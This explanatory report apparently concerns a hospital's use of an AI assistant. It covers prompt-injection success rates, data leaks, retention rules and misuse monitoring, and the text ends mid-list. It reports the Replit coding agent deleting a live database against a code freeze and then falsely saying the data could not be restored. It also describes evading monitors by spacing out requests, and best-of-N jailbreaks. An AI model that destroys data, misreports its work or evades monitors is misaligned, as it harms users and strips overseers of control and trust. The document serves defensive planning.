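Real attempts aren't independent, because some tasks are easy to hijack and others resist almost every attack. A strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. Assuming independence therefore overstates the danger over many attempts, but the danger still rises well above that of a single try.

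The setting can matter more than the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. A hospital can't assume that a rate from either setting applies to discharge letters.

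Attackers can also try many targets at once. Anthropic notes that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that falls for it. Even if each attempt had only a 0.1% chance of success, a letter sent to a thousand hospitals would succeed about once on average.

Attackers outside a laboratory usually don't know how the hospital has set up its assistant, may not learn why an attempt failed, and risk discovery with each attempt. This makes a detector more valuable as an alarm than as a barrier. If it flags 78% of hostile letters and the hospital investigates each flag, the chance that three hostile letters all go unnoticed is about 1%. The hospital can only investigate every flag if false alarms are rare enough.

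By June 2026, one assistant had withstood about 6,000 prompt injection attacks. Willison (2026) accepted that training had made injection much harder, but still advised against deploying a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. As a statistical rule of thumb, if 6,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ 6,000, or 0.05%, and a more skilful attacker could succeed more often. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

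Willison's advice would rule out an assistant that can email any record to any address, but it could still allow one that can only send a single letter to an address in the hospital's directory. A successful prompt injection would then usually expose one patient's details to another medical practice. That is still a breach, but busy staff already send letters to the wrong practice by mistake.

### Deletion without an attacker

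Agents can also destroy data without being attacked. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building software with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his live database even though he had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*).

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* repeated this claim, but the software engineer Jack Vanlightly reports that Lemkin recovered the data with the restore function. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible" and that the company had backups.

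The code freeze was an instruction in a prompt, and the agent still had a login that could delete the database. Removing that permission would have protected the data regardless of how the model interpreted its instructions. After a loss, staff should follow a written recovery procedure rather than rely on the agent's account of what can be recovered.

Vanlightly describes a second case from the same month, in which Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, deleted a user's files. The user, Anurag Gupta, concluded that the agent had failed to create a new folder, hadn't noticed, and then moved his files to it one by one. Because the folder didn't exist, each file overwrote the one before. A person might have made the same error but would probably have checked after the first file.

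Newer models seem to make such mistakes less often. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, without the confirmation policy, GPT-5.6 Sol took destructive actions in 2.9% of the relevant tests and Astra took them in none. But the tests covered a limited range of workplace software. A single deletion can also do serious harm, so the hospital still needs protection that doesn't depend on the model.

The simplest safeguard is a separate test environment. While programmers are developing the assistant, it should work on a copy of the record system that contains only invented patients, and use a login that the real system rejects. Replit began separating its customers' development databases from their live ones after Lemkin's case.

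In the live system, the hospital can make most actions reversible. A delete command can move a letter to a bin for 30 days, and an edit can save a new version while keeping the old one. Backups protect against actions that can't be reversed, but only if the agent's login can't reach them. Otherwise the agent could delete both the records and the backups in one mistake. Hourly backups would limit the loss to an hour of notes, compared with a full day for nightly ones. Staff also need to practise restoring the data, because a backup that nobody has tested may not work.

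A backup can restore data that someone has deleted or altered, but none of these measures can undo the disclosure when a letter goes to the wrong person. The hospital can make sending partly reversible by holding each outgoing letter for ten minutes, so that a doctor who notices a wrong address can cancel it.

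## Keeping prompts and outputs confidential

Even if the hospital's assistant sends every letter to the right address, the patient's details pass through networks, disks and processors that other companies run. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. How much that helps depends on whether the data is crossing a network, stored on a disk or being processed.

| State of the data | What ordinary encryption prevents | Who holds the keys | Who can still read the text |
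|---|---|---|---|
| In transit (moving over a network) | Reading it on the way | The computers at each end of the connection | The provider, and any company that handles its incoming connections |
| At rest (stored) | Reading a stolen disk | Usually the provider or its cloud company, sometimes the hospital | Anyone the storage system admits |
| In use (in a processor) | Nothing, because the model needs readable text | Nobody needs one | Whoever controls the machine |

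### On the network

TLS, the encryption that web browsers use, sets up a new secret key for each connection, so someone who taps the hospital's internet line sees only scrambled data. But TLS protects the text only as far as the machine that decrypts it, which may not belong to the provider. According to OpenAI's data documentation, the company uses Cloudflare, a network company, to decrypt requests sent to its American and European addresses, so the hospital has to trust Cloudflare too.

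TLS also hides what a message says but not how long it is:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

Chat services usually send an answer a few words at a time, so an eavesdropper can record the size and timing of each piece. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this pattern reveals a conversation's topic. They sent 28 models many versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to pick out the topic from the encrypted traffic. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 97% on a scale where 100% is perfect and about 50% is guessing.

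They also project that an eavesdropper could find 5 to 20% of the conversations on the topic with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was about it. They advise caution about this projection, which the data can't really support. Even if none of the 11,716 unrelated questions had caused a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ 11,716, or about one in 3,900. At that rate, the eavesdropper would average about 2.6 false alarms and at most 0.2 real finds in 10,000 conversations.

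McDonald and Bar Or collected their data before any provider responded. By October 2025, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had introduced fixes, while some other providers had declined to do so or never replied. One fix adds random-length filler to each piece of the answer. For one model, it lowered the attack's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, but the researchers think the remaining risk is probably not practical with current techniques.

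Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, showed that traffic can still reveal which of six kinds of request a user has sent, with 76.7% accuracy compared with 17% for guessing. They ran small open models on their own server and included only requests of those six kinds, so the attack would probably be less accurate against a busy commercial service. The kinds were also broad, such as summarising or writing code. Neither study tested whether traffic can distinguish a letter about HIV from one about a broken hip.

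The hospital can remove most of the pattern by asking the provider to send each letter in one piece, since the doctor doesn't need to watch it appear. An eavesdropper would still see the letter's total length.

### What a service stores in order to work

After decrypting the text, the provider may keep a copy to check for misuse, which creates other problems. It may also keep a copy because a feature needs it. OpenAI calls data kept for features "application state", and its documentation lists a good deal of it.

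| What OpenAI stores | Purpose | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Responses from its main interface | Continuing a conversation later | At least 30 days by default |
| Saved conversations | The same | Until the customer deletes them |
| Uploaded files | Use in later requests | Until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date the customer set |
| Answers produced in the background | Letting the customer's software collect them | About ten minutes |
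| Prompt cache | Not processing the same opening text twice | Up to 24 hours |
| Files in a hosted workspace | Letting the model run code | Until the workspace expires or the customer deletes it |

A programmer at the hospital who leaves the first setting unchanged therefore stores every discharge letter with OpenAI for a month. One line of code turns this storage off. So does zero data retention, under which a provider doesn't keep prompts and outputs, but saved conversations and uploaded files are still stored.

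The prompt cache holds numbers that the model computed from the text, not the text itself. When requests begin with the same system prompt, the provider can reuse those numbers and answer faster. If customers share a cache, somebody who sends guesses and times the answers can learn whether another customer recently sent the same words. McDonald and Bar Or describe this attack, drawing on earlier research. Nobody could guess a whole chart this way, but guessing the one blank in a standard form is more realistic. Giving each customer a separate cache prevents the attack.

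If an assistant sends a patient's medications to another company's tool to check for drug interactions, that company's retention policy applies to the data it receives. OpenAI excludes live web search from the agreement it signs with American customers who handle health data.

Large OpenAI customers can encrypt their application state with keys they manage. If a hospital withdraws its key, for example, OpenAI can no longer read the hospital's stored letters. But the service must be able to use the key while it is running, so this gives little protection against an intruder who has taken over the service.

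### How chats have leaked

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's chats, and possibly the first message of a new chat. OpenAI traced this to a fault in open-source software that fetched user data from a cache over shared connections. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next user could receive it. A change that night caused a spike in cancellations. The fault may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour window, though OpenAI believes very few people saw them.

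Encryption could not have prevented this leak, because the server had already decrypted the data for its own software. OpenAI added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it. A hospital that caches records needs the same check for patients.

In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database on the public internet with no password. It contained chat histories, and any visitor could take full control of it, as Fortune (2025) reported. Wiz took only minutes to find the database and counted more than a million log entries in it.

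A similar exposure came to light in October 2026 at 302.ai, which resells access to other companies' models. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) reports that 17.6 million files were open to anyone, including more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information. Nobody has confirmed that the chat logs were stolen. Disk encryption does not protect against mistakes like these, because the storage system decrypts files for anyone it allows to read them.

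A supplier can lose data too. In November 2025, attackers used a phishing text message to break into Mixpanel, an analytics company that tracked how developers used OpenAI's website, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025). The attackers took identifying details of some customers, but OpenAI reported that they got no chats, requests or passwords, which Mixpanel had no reason to hold for web analytics.

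Suppliers that do handle prompts are a bigger worry. From July to November 2026, HD Moore, a researcher at the security company Dragos, sent about two million prompts through AI services. Each prompt contained a fake secret, such as a password or the key to an empty cloud account. Each secret went to a single provider, once, and Moore controlled the systems that would register any attempt to use it (Faisal, 2026, *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*). An attempt therefore revealed which route had leaked. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports breaches at three providers, stolen prompts, and services that ignored zero-retention settings. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers, has since removed three of them, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*.

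If someone tries the passwords sent to a provider, that is strong evidence against the provider, but if no one does, that is only weak evidence in its favour, since a thief looking for medical histories would have no reason to try them. The hospital could still adapt the method by sending test requests about an invented patient whose notes contain a unique web address, and investigating if anyone visits it.

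Arghire (2026) reports in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* that hackers also steal the access tokens that let software use a model. They mostly want to run models at someone else's expense. But a stolen token may also give them access to files and conversations the owner has stored with the provider, which is a good reason to store few of them there.

### Confidential computing

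The last row of the first table is the hardest to fix, because a model can't summarise a chart it can't read. Confidential computing lets the model read the chart while keeping it from the people who run the machine. For the hospital it would work roughly like this:

1. The processor sets aside an isolated area of memory and encrypts it with a key that never leaves the chip. The rest of the machine, including its administrators, can't read inside.
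2. The hardware measures the program that loads into this area. The measurement is a hash, a short number that changes if even one character of the program changes.
3. The hardware signs the measurement with a secret key that belongs to that chip. The signed statement is called an attestation.
4. The hospital's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of a program it has approved. Only if they match does it release the key to the chart.
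5. The program decrypts the chart, runs the model, encrypts the letter for the hospital and deletes the rest.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a large system of this type that runs models for iPhones and other Apple devices. The phone carries out the fourth step itself. It encrypts each request so that only certain servers can read it, and accepts only servers whose measurements match software in a public log. Apple can't remove an entry from that log without being noticed, and it publishes the software so that outsiders can inspect it.

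Apple also left out tools that most data centres rely on, such as remote login and general-purpose logging, because an engineer fixing a fault can accidentally copy users' data with them. Each server creates a new storage key when it restarts, which makes any leftover data unreadable. A relay run by an outside company hides the phone's internet address, so an attacker who has broken into one server can't steer a particular person's requests to it.

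Private Cloud Compute originally used only Apple's chips and data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes its 2026 extension to Google's data centres, using hardware from NVIDIA, Intel and Google. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation must rest on at least two independent manufacturers. Apple announced the extension before all the protections were in place, and planned to phase them in during a summer preview.

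### What still depends on trust

The hospital still has to trust the chips. In October 2025 university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from Intel and AMD hardware using equipment that costs less than $1,000 and attaches to a server's memory. With the right key, an attacker can forge an attestation that makes an unprotected machine look protected. The attack requires physical access to the server, so it is more useful to a dishonest data-centre employee than to a thief on the internet, and confidential computing is supposed to protect against such employees. Apple writes that it does not rely on the technology alone and keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in its system.

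An attestation also proves only which program is running. If the approved program has a bug that writes prompts to a log, the hardware will still protect and run that program. Someone competent has to examine the software, but Apple publishes most of it only in compiled form, which is slow to read. Apple also decides which software its devices accept, so it could approve a bad version, though it would have to do so publicly.

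The security consultancy Trail of Bits considered Apple's design far better than many others, but noted in *PCC* (2024) that Apple can keep its promise to retain nothing only while the system just answers requests. If Apple trained a model on the requests, the model would retain something of them. Confidential computing also doesn't hide the length of an answer on the network, or stop a hostile email from making an assistant send the finished letter to the wrong person.

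### The hospital's own machines

A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers doesn't need to trust a provider with its data. It holds all the encryption keys, and patient charts never leave the building. The main obstacles are cost and technical skill.

Suppose a server with eight AI chips costs $400,000, lasts four years and uses $10,000 of electricity a year. That is $110,000 a year before paying anyone to look after it. Suppose a rented model instead costs $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, and the hospital makes 80,000 requests a year, about as many as Duke's Scout logged. If each request contains 20,000 tokens of patient record and returns 500 tokens:

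80,000 × ($0.06 + $0.0075) = $5,400 a year

These prices are only illustrative, and a smaller model on a single chip would narrow the gap considerably. But a server that sits idle most of the day is expensive, so owning one makes more sense for a hospital group than for a clinic.

The hospital would also have to secure the server, which many organisations do badly. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI services exposed on the internet, only 2% of them behind a standard web login. Mysterium sells privacy software, and some of the other services may check users in another way, but 2% is still alarmingly low. A patient's chart is probably safer with a careful provider than on a server that a hospital department set up but doesn't maintain.

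### Computing on encrypted text

Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust either the provider or its chips with the text. It encrypts numbers in such a way that a computer can add and multiply them without decrypting them. If E(a) is the encrypted form of a, then:

E(a) + E(b) = E(a + b)

E(a) × E(b) = E(a × b)

Additions and multiplications can reproduce or closely approximate every computation in a language model. The provider could therefore turn an encrypted chart into an encrypted letter, and only the hospital could read either.

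The drawback is speed. Each encrypted number includes some random noise, which grows with every multiplication, and the computer has to keep reducing it through a slow procedure called bootstrapping. In *THOR* (2024), Moon, Yoo and colleagues needed about ten minutes on one graphics chip to run BERT-base, a small model from 2018, on 128 tokens. Without encryption this takes a fraction of a second. A model that writes text has to run once for every token, so at that speed a 400-token letter would take:

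400 × 10 minutes = 4,000 minutes ≈ 2.8 days

Cutting this to 30 seconds would take an 8,000-fold speedup, and a model that writes good letters is at least tens of times larger than BERT-base. Newer methods are faster but still seem far too slow for discharge letters. The technique is more realistic for small calculations, such as a risk score based on twenty laboratory results.

### Memorised training data

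Private text can also leak from the model itself. Models are trained to predict the next token, and the easiest way to predict a distinctive passage, especially one that appears many times, is to memorise it. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries and got ChatGPT to repeat more than 10,000 passages of its training data, including some people's contact details.

Training data contains secrets that models should not reveal. Ayrey (2026), in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, searched every public dataset on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and found 221,303 passwords and keys that still worked. One gave access to personal information on an estimated 3.7% of the world's population. Models could have memorised these secrets, but the scan does not show whether any did.

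Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its API unless the customer agrees. A hospital takes a greater risk when it trains a model on its own letters to teach it the house style. The record system checks who may open a chart, but the trained model has no such check, so it could show a billing clerk a sentence from a psychiatric letter that the clerk is not allowed to open.

Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise during training. It limits how much any one record can change the result:

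chance of a given result with the record ≤ e^ε × chance without it

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy but requires more noise, which makes the model worse. At ε = 1, including a letter in the training data can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. A patient with fifty letters gets much weaker protection unless the hospital treats all fifty as one record. It is usually simpler to train on invented letters and let the software fetch real charts when a doctor asks.

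### Court orders

A court order can also override a provider's promise to delete chats. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those in chats that users had deleted. The newspaper wanted evidence of the model reproducing its articles. The order covered consumer accounts and ordinary API use, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero data retention.

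OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended that September, though it had to keep much of what it had already saved. A later order required it to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

The newspaper had a fair argument, since a company being sued shouldn't delete possible evidence. But the users were not parties to the case, and many had deleted their chats because OpenAI had told them that deletion would work. The second order required only a sample. If the court had ordered a sample at the start, that might have served the newspaper nearly as well without keeping everyone's deleted chats for months.

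A hospital with an ordinary account could have had patients' details in that store, and encryption would not have kept them from the court, because OpenAI held the keys. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) notes that chatbot conversations can be obtained in legal proceedings. This would still be a risk if the hospital ran its own model, because a judge can ask for the hospital's logs as easily as the provider's. The hospital can reduce what it stores by deleting its logs on a fixed schedule, as far as the law allows, but it has to suspend the schedule once it expects a lawsuit.

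## When guarding against misuse puts data at risk

A provider that deletes every prompt after answering it leaves little data for a thief to steal or a court to demand, but it can no longer detect a plan spread over many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which somebody asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Security staff routinely ask both questions, so there is no good reason to block either one with a filter that reads one conversation at a time.

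The hospital wants the provider to notice misuse, such as a thief stealing the key that the hospital's assistant uses and planning attacks with it. It also wants to keep data confidential, so it would rather the provider not store its patients' letters.

### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and an attacker is twice as likely as an honest user to send a certain kind of request. Each such request then doubles the odds that the account belongs to an attacker:

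odds after n requests = (1 ÷ 99,999) × 2ⁿ

| Requests of this kind | Chance that the account belongs to an attacker |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 0.002% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 15 | 25% |
| 20 | 91% |
| 25 | 99.7% |

A provider can learn almost nothing about an account from one request, but twenty give it good reason to investigate. About one in eleven of the accounts it investigated would still belong to honest users.

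The calculation assumes that the requests are independent, so that an honest user who sends one is no more likely to send another. Real requests are rarely independent. A toxicologist who asks one question about poisons will probably ask twenty, because she works with poisons. If all twenty reflect that single fact, they double the odds only once, and the chance that she is an attacker stays at 0.002%. Software that treated them as independent would put it at 91%. If twenty requests fall into four unrelated groups of five, and the requests within each group follow from one another, they count as four pieces of evidence and raise the chance to 0.016%.

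Dependence between questions can also strengthen the evidence. Suppose 10% of attackers and 10% of honest users ask about a weakness in some program, and the same percentages ask what its security tools detect. Neither question alone helps the provider distinguish attackers from honest users. But if attackers who ask one always ask the other, while honest users ask them independently, then 10% of attackers ask both and only 1% of honest users do. The pair is ten times as common among attackers, but the provider can use this only if its system keeps a record of the first question.

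Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives another example, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. Honest users seldom do this, so the repetition is strong evidence of misuse, though each variation should not be counted as a separate clue.

An attacker can exploit a short retention period by spacing out requests. If the provider keeps records for 30 days and the attacker in the table sends one request every two days, the records never hold more than 15 of them, and the chance of detection never rises above 25%. Spreading the requests over twenty accounts works even better, unless the provider can link the accounts. The provider can respond by keeping records for longer and comparing more of them, but this also gives a thief more data to steal.

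### What providers keep

An abuse-monitoring log is a record of prompts and outputs that a provider keeps to detect misuse. OpenAI generates one by default for most uses of its API and keeps it for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs it to protect its services or other people. The log can also include the results of OpenAI's classifiers.

Under zero data retention, OpenAI leaves the customer's text out of this log. Customers need OpenAI's approval and become responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its policies. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consultancy Convective, points out that OpenAI's promise that its personnel cannot review the text does not cover automated systems, which still process all of it.

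A customer also can't easily confirm that a provider deletes anything. HD Moore's test with fake secrets found services that ignored zero-retention settings.

For a hospital that makes 80,000 requests a year, a 30-day log would contain:

80,000 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 6,600 requests

Many of these would include several pages of a patient's record. A provider with a thousand such customers would hold 6.6 million of them.

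### The 30-day rule

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it began requiring 30-day data retention for both models on every platform that offered them. The rule also applies to their successors. Anthropic already kept most customers' data, so the change affected only organisations with a zero-retention arrangement.

Anthropic's staff cannot read the retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system has flagged it, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them or its systems have flagged them. It can keep flagged conversations for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*. This exception could matter a good deal to a hospital. False alarms are concentrated among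 specialists, so the patient details that Anthropic keeps longest might well be those in the hospital toxicologists' conversations.

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing their data would break privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That claim is too broad. The GDPR limits why and for how long a company may store personal data but does not forbid storage. American health-privacy law lets a supplier keep patient data if it signs a contract to protect the data. Anthropic advises customers with health data to use an arrangement built around such a contract and tells them they don't also need zero retention.

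Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* gives a more convincing explanation. Adding Anthropic to the companies trusted with their data meant these firms had to notify customers, rework contracts and satisfy internal storage rules. Many must also follow rules about who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. They could accept human review of suspicious conversations, but only by their own staff, who already had the training and clearance.

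In an August risk report, which Axios quotes, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, but called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks". A week later, OpenAI announced that it would not follow.

A hospital could work around the rule fairly easily. The rule covers only Anthropic's most capable models, and a discharge letter probably doesn't need one. Customers can also turn on retention for a single workspace. The hospital could write its letters with another model under zero retention, and let its programmers use Fable in a separate workspace that contains only invented patient records.

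### Leaving the records with the customer

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. It looks for patterns across related requests while the text stays out of OpenAI's hands. According to Convective, which summarises OpenAI's guide for customers, it works like this:

1. A classifier checks each exchange, as before.
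2. If the classifier refers an exchange for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and the answer and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage. They expire after 30 days, and the customer must not delete them sooner.
3. OpenAI keeps an index and a note of where each record is, but no copy. If the customer manages its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone can't open the record.
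4. When automated software finds a worrying pattern, the customer gets a full alert. OpenAI learns only the category and severity, and can use these to decide whether to act against the account.

Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers, including the security chiefs of large American banks. Automated software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. Customers must still store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor, but can do so in their own cloud accounts, as The Stack reported. CX Today's headline, which said Anthropic had dropped its retention requirement, was less accurate.

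| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | The customer's cloud storage, or OpenAI's in a second version | The customer's cloud storage |
| Which text | Exchanges that a classifier refers, plus a sample | A rolling window of prompts and answers |
| Who holds the keys | The customer, if it chooses to | The customer, if it chooses to |
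| Who gets an alert | The customer in full, OpenAI in outline | The customer |
| Who reviews it | The customer | The customer |
| What the provider keeps regardless | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse | Whatever the law requires, and possibly flagged conversations |
| Status in late November 2026 | Phased rollout since 22 September | Public beta |

OpenAI's version stores less patient data, but it may miss patterns whose parts all look innocent, such as Houze's two questions. If neither is suspicious enough for the classifier to refer, each is stored only if it is sampled. If the system sampled one exchange in ten, it would store both only 1% of the time. Anthropic's version appears to store everything in the window, so it could compare the two. But Help Net Security notes that Anthropic has not disclosed how long the window is, and an attacker could defeat a short one by spacing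 requests out.

Both companies' software has to decrypt the text to read it, so customers depend on that software not to show the text to anyone else. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, proposes using confidential computing to prove which program is running, and lists software updates among the unsolved problems. The provider has to keep changing the monitor because attackers change their methods. A customer that has examined one version would have to examine the next one too, or trust that it doesn't put more text into its alerts.

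OpenAI scans incoming images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps any image its classifier flags for human review, even under zero retention. American law requires providers to report such material when they find it. Medical photographs can trigger the classifier by mistake. In 2022 the New York Times reported that Google had closed a father's account, and that police had investigated him, after he photographed his toddler's groin for a doctor. The police cleared him. If a children's ward sends photographs to an assistant, a reviewer at the provider may occasionally see one.

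Anthropic's exceptions are less clear. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the data have moved to the customer's storage, and that their staff can't review the conversations. But a passage in Anthropic's documentation headed "Retention regardless of arrangement" allows it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even under zero retention. A hospital should get a written answer on whether that passage applies to it.

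### What the new systems cost a hospital

Anthropic's system entered public beta in late November for customers who use Claude through Anthropic, Amazon or Google, with Microsoft to follow. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service or a Google-managed deployment, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data never leave that company's environment.

Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud company for storage. The hospital pays a trivial amount because 6,600 requests, each containing 20,000 tokens of patient record at about four bytes per token, take up roughly half a gigabyte.

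The lost features could matter more. Under the new system, Anthropic refuses batch jobs, which process many requests together when the results aren't needed immediately, and does not run agents on its own service. A customer that manages its own encryption key also loses structured outputs, which force the model's answers and tool calls into a fixed format, on the most capable models. A hospital that wanted its own key would therefore have to write software to check that each of the model's requests to send an email had exactly one recipient and one attachment, though it should probably do that anyway.

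Less than a month after calling retention essential, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the system was ready. The two positions are compatible if those customers were unlikely to misuse the models, but this suggests that retention matters more for some customers than for others.

### When the customer is the misuser

Both systems have the customer review alerts, which works well if the misuser is an outsider with a stolen key. Each of the thief's requests looks ordinary on its own, but the hospital knows that nobody on its staff is studying power station control systems, and it can cancel the key. This case is realistic, since Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers.

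Someone still has to read the alert. If it arrives at 6 p.m. on a Friday and the hospital's security office opens at 8 a.m. on Monday, the thief has 62 hours before anyone there sees it. Pogorelec reports that customers can feed Anthropic's alerts into the software that collects their other security warnings. A large hospital may already monitor that software around the clock, but a small clinic may have only one technician, who also has other duties. Because the alerts contain no prompts or answers, that technician would also have to find the right conversations in the clinic's storage and work out what they mean.

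Employees are a more difficult case. The billing clerk's fraud would probably not trigger an alert, because the monitoring focuses on cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials. A security officer who receives the alerts can dismiss those about their own misuse. Sending copies of the alerts to another department would help.

The design is weakest when the whole organisation is misusing the system, for example a company set up by an intelligence service. The spies then learn from the alerts that they have been detected, and roughly why. They could change their methods until the alerts stopped.

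OpenAI's version has some protection against this because OpenAI also learns the category and severity of each alert. It can suspend the account without reading anything, but that is a serious decision to make on very little evidence. A customer can appeal by sharing the relevant conversations, but a hospital might first have to remove patients' details, and a dishonest company could share only harmless conversations.

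OpenAI has therefore also reserved the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then keep the text that its classifiers flag and have people read it. It must notify the customer in writing beforehand, which is fair to honest customers but gives dishonest ones time to stop or move elsewhere. In a milder version, OpenAI stores the text encrypted on its own machines, and nobody reads it unless the law requires it.

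Anthropic's announcement describes alerts to the customer but doesn't mention Anthropic receiving a copy. The ordinary filters still check every request, and Anthropic might be able to use its right to keep flagged conversations. Otherwise, Anthropic relies mainly on choosing its customers well. It developed the system with organisations like Wells Fargo and Mastercard, which are unlikely to be fronts for spies. The danger will grow if Anthropic offers the same terms to thousands of smaller companies that it knows less about.

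Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argued in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that zero data retention moves the work of investigating misuse to the customer without reducing it. An honest customer may investigate better than the provider could, since it knows its own staff, but a dishonest one has no reason to investigate.

### Copies of passports

When providers screen customers, they collect identity documents and selfies, which creates another store of sensitive data. These records are more useful to a thief than most passwords because people can't change their face or date of birth the way they can change a password.

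In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that an intruder had accessed a system that an outside company used to handle Discord's customer support. Discord estimated that the breach might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Those users had sent them to appeal decisions about their age, so a measure meant to protect children had put other people's identities at risk.

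The documents were there because they were needed for appeals. A service can check a passport, record that the person passed, and delete the picture within minutes, but an appeal requires someone to look at the document, often at another company and days later. Flagged conversations pose a similar problem, since the provider deletes routine material and keeps whatever needs a closer look.

Verification records for security professionals may be especially attractive to attackers. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of the people whom a provider allows to write working exploits to choose whom to bribe or impersonate, even if the list included no passport photographs. The provider could reduce the risk by storing only the result of each check, the date and the type of document, but it would then find it harder to investigate a forgery discovered months later. Hiring a specialist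 company to do the checks doesn't remove the risk, because that company then holds documents for many providers.

### Reasoning that only looked unreadable

Some providers encrypt a model's written reasoning to keep rivals from training their own models on it. The customer's software receives the reasoning as a block of scrambled text and sends it back with the next request so that the model can continue where it stopped. This also suits zero retention, since the provider doesn't have to store the reasoning between requests, but the block stays in the customer's logs.

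In August 2026 it emerged that outsiders could recover the reasoning from such blocks. This exposed private data in agents' logs, because a model working on private material repeats some of it while reasoning. At the hospital, a block might contain a patient's diagnosis and the assistant's reasoning about which details to leave out of a letter.

The flaw was in one respect worse than an ordinary leak, because the encryption meant to protect the provider's secrets also made customer data harder to notice, and people take more care with text they can read. A programmer who would never post a patient's chart online might remove every visible name from a log full of scrambled blocks and then share it to get help with a fault.

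Anthropic's October measures against the extraction of reasoning cannot protect a log that someone has already copied and read. The hospital should treat encrypted blocks like the charts they came from. It should delete the blocks when a task ends and remove them from any log before the log leaves the hospital.

### Whether safety requires retention

The argument that providers must keep their customers' text depends on six claims:

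1. Some serious misuse shows only across many requests.
2. A system that detects it has to remember something between requests.
3. It has to remember the text itself.
4. The provider has to hold that text.
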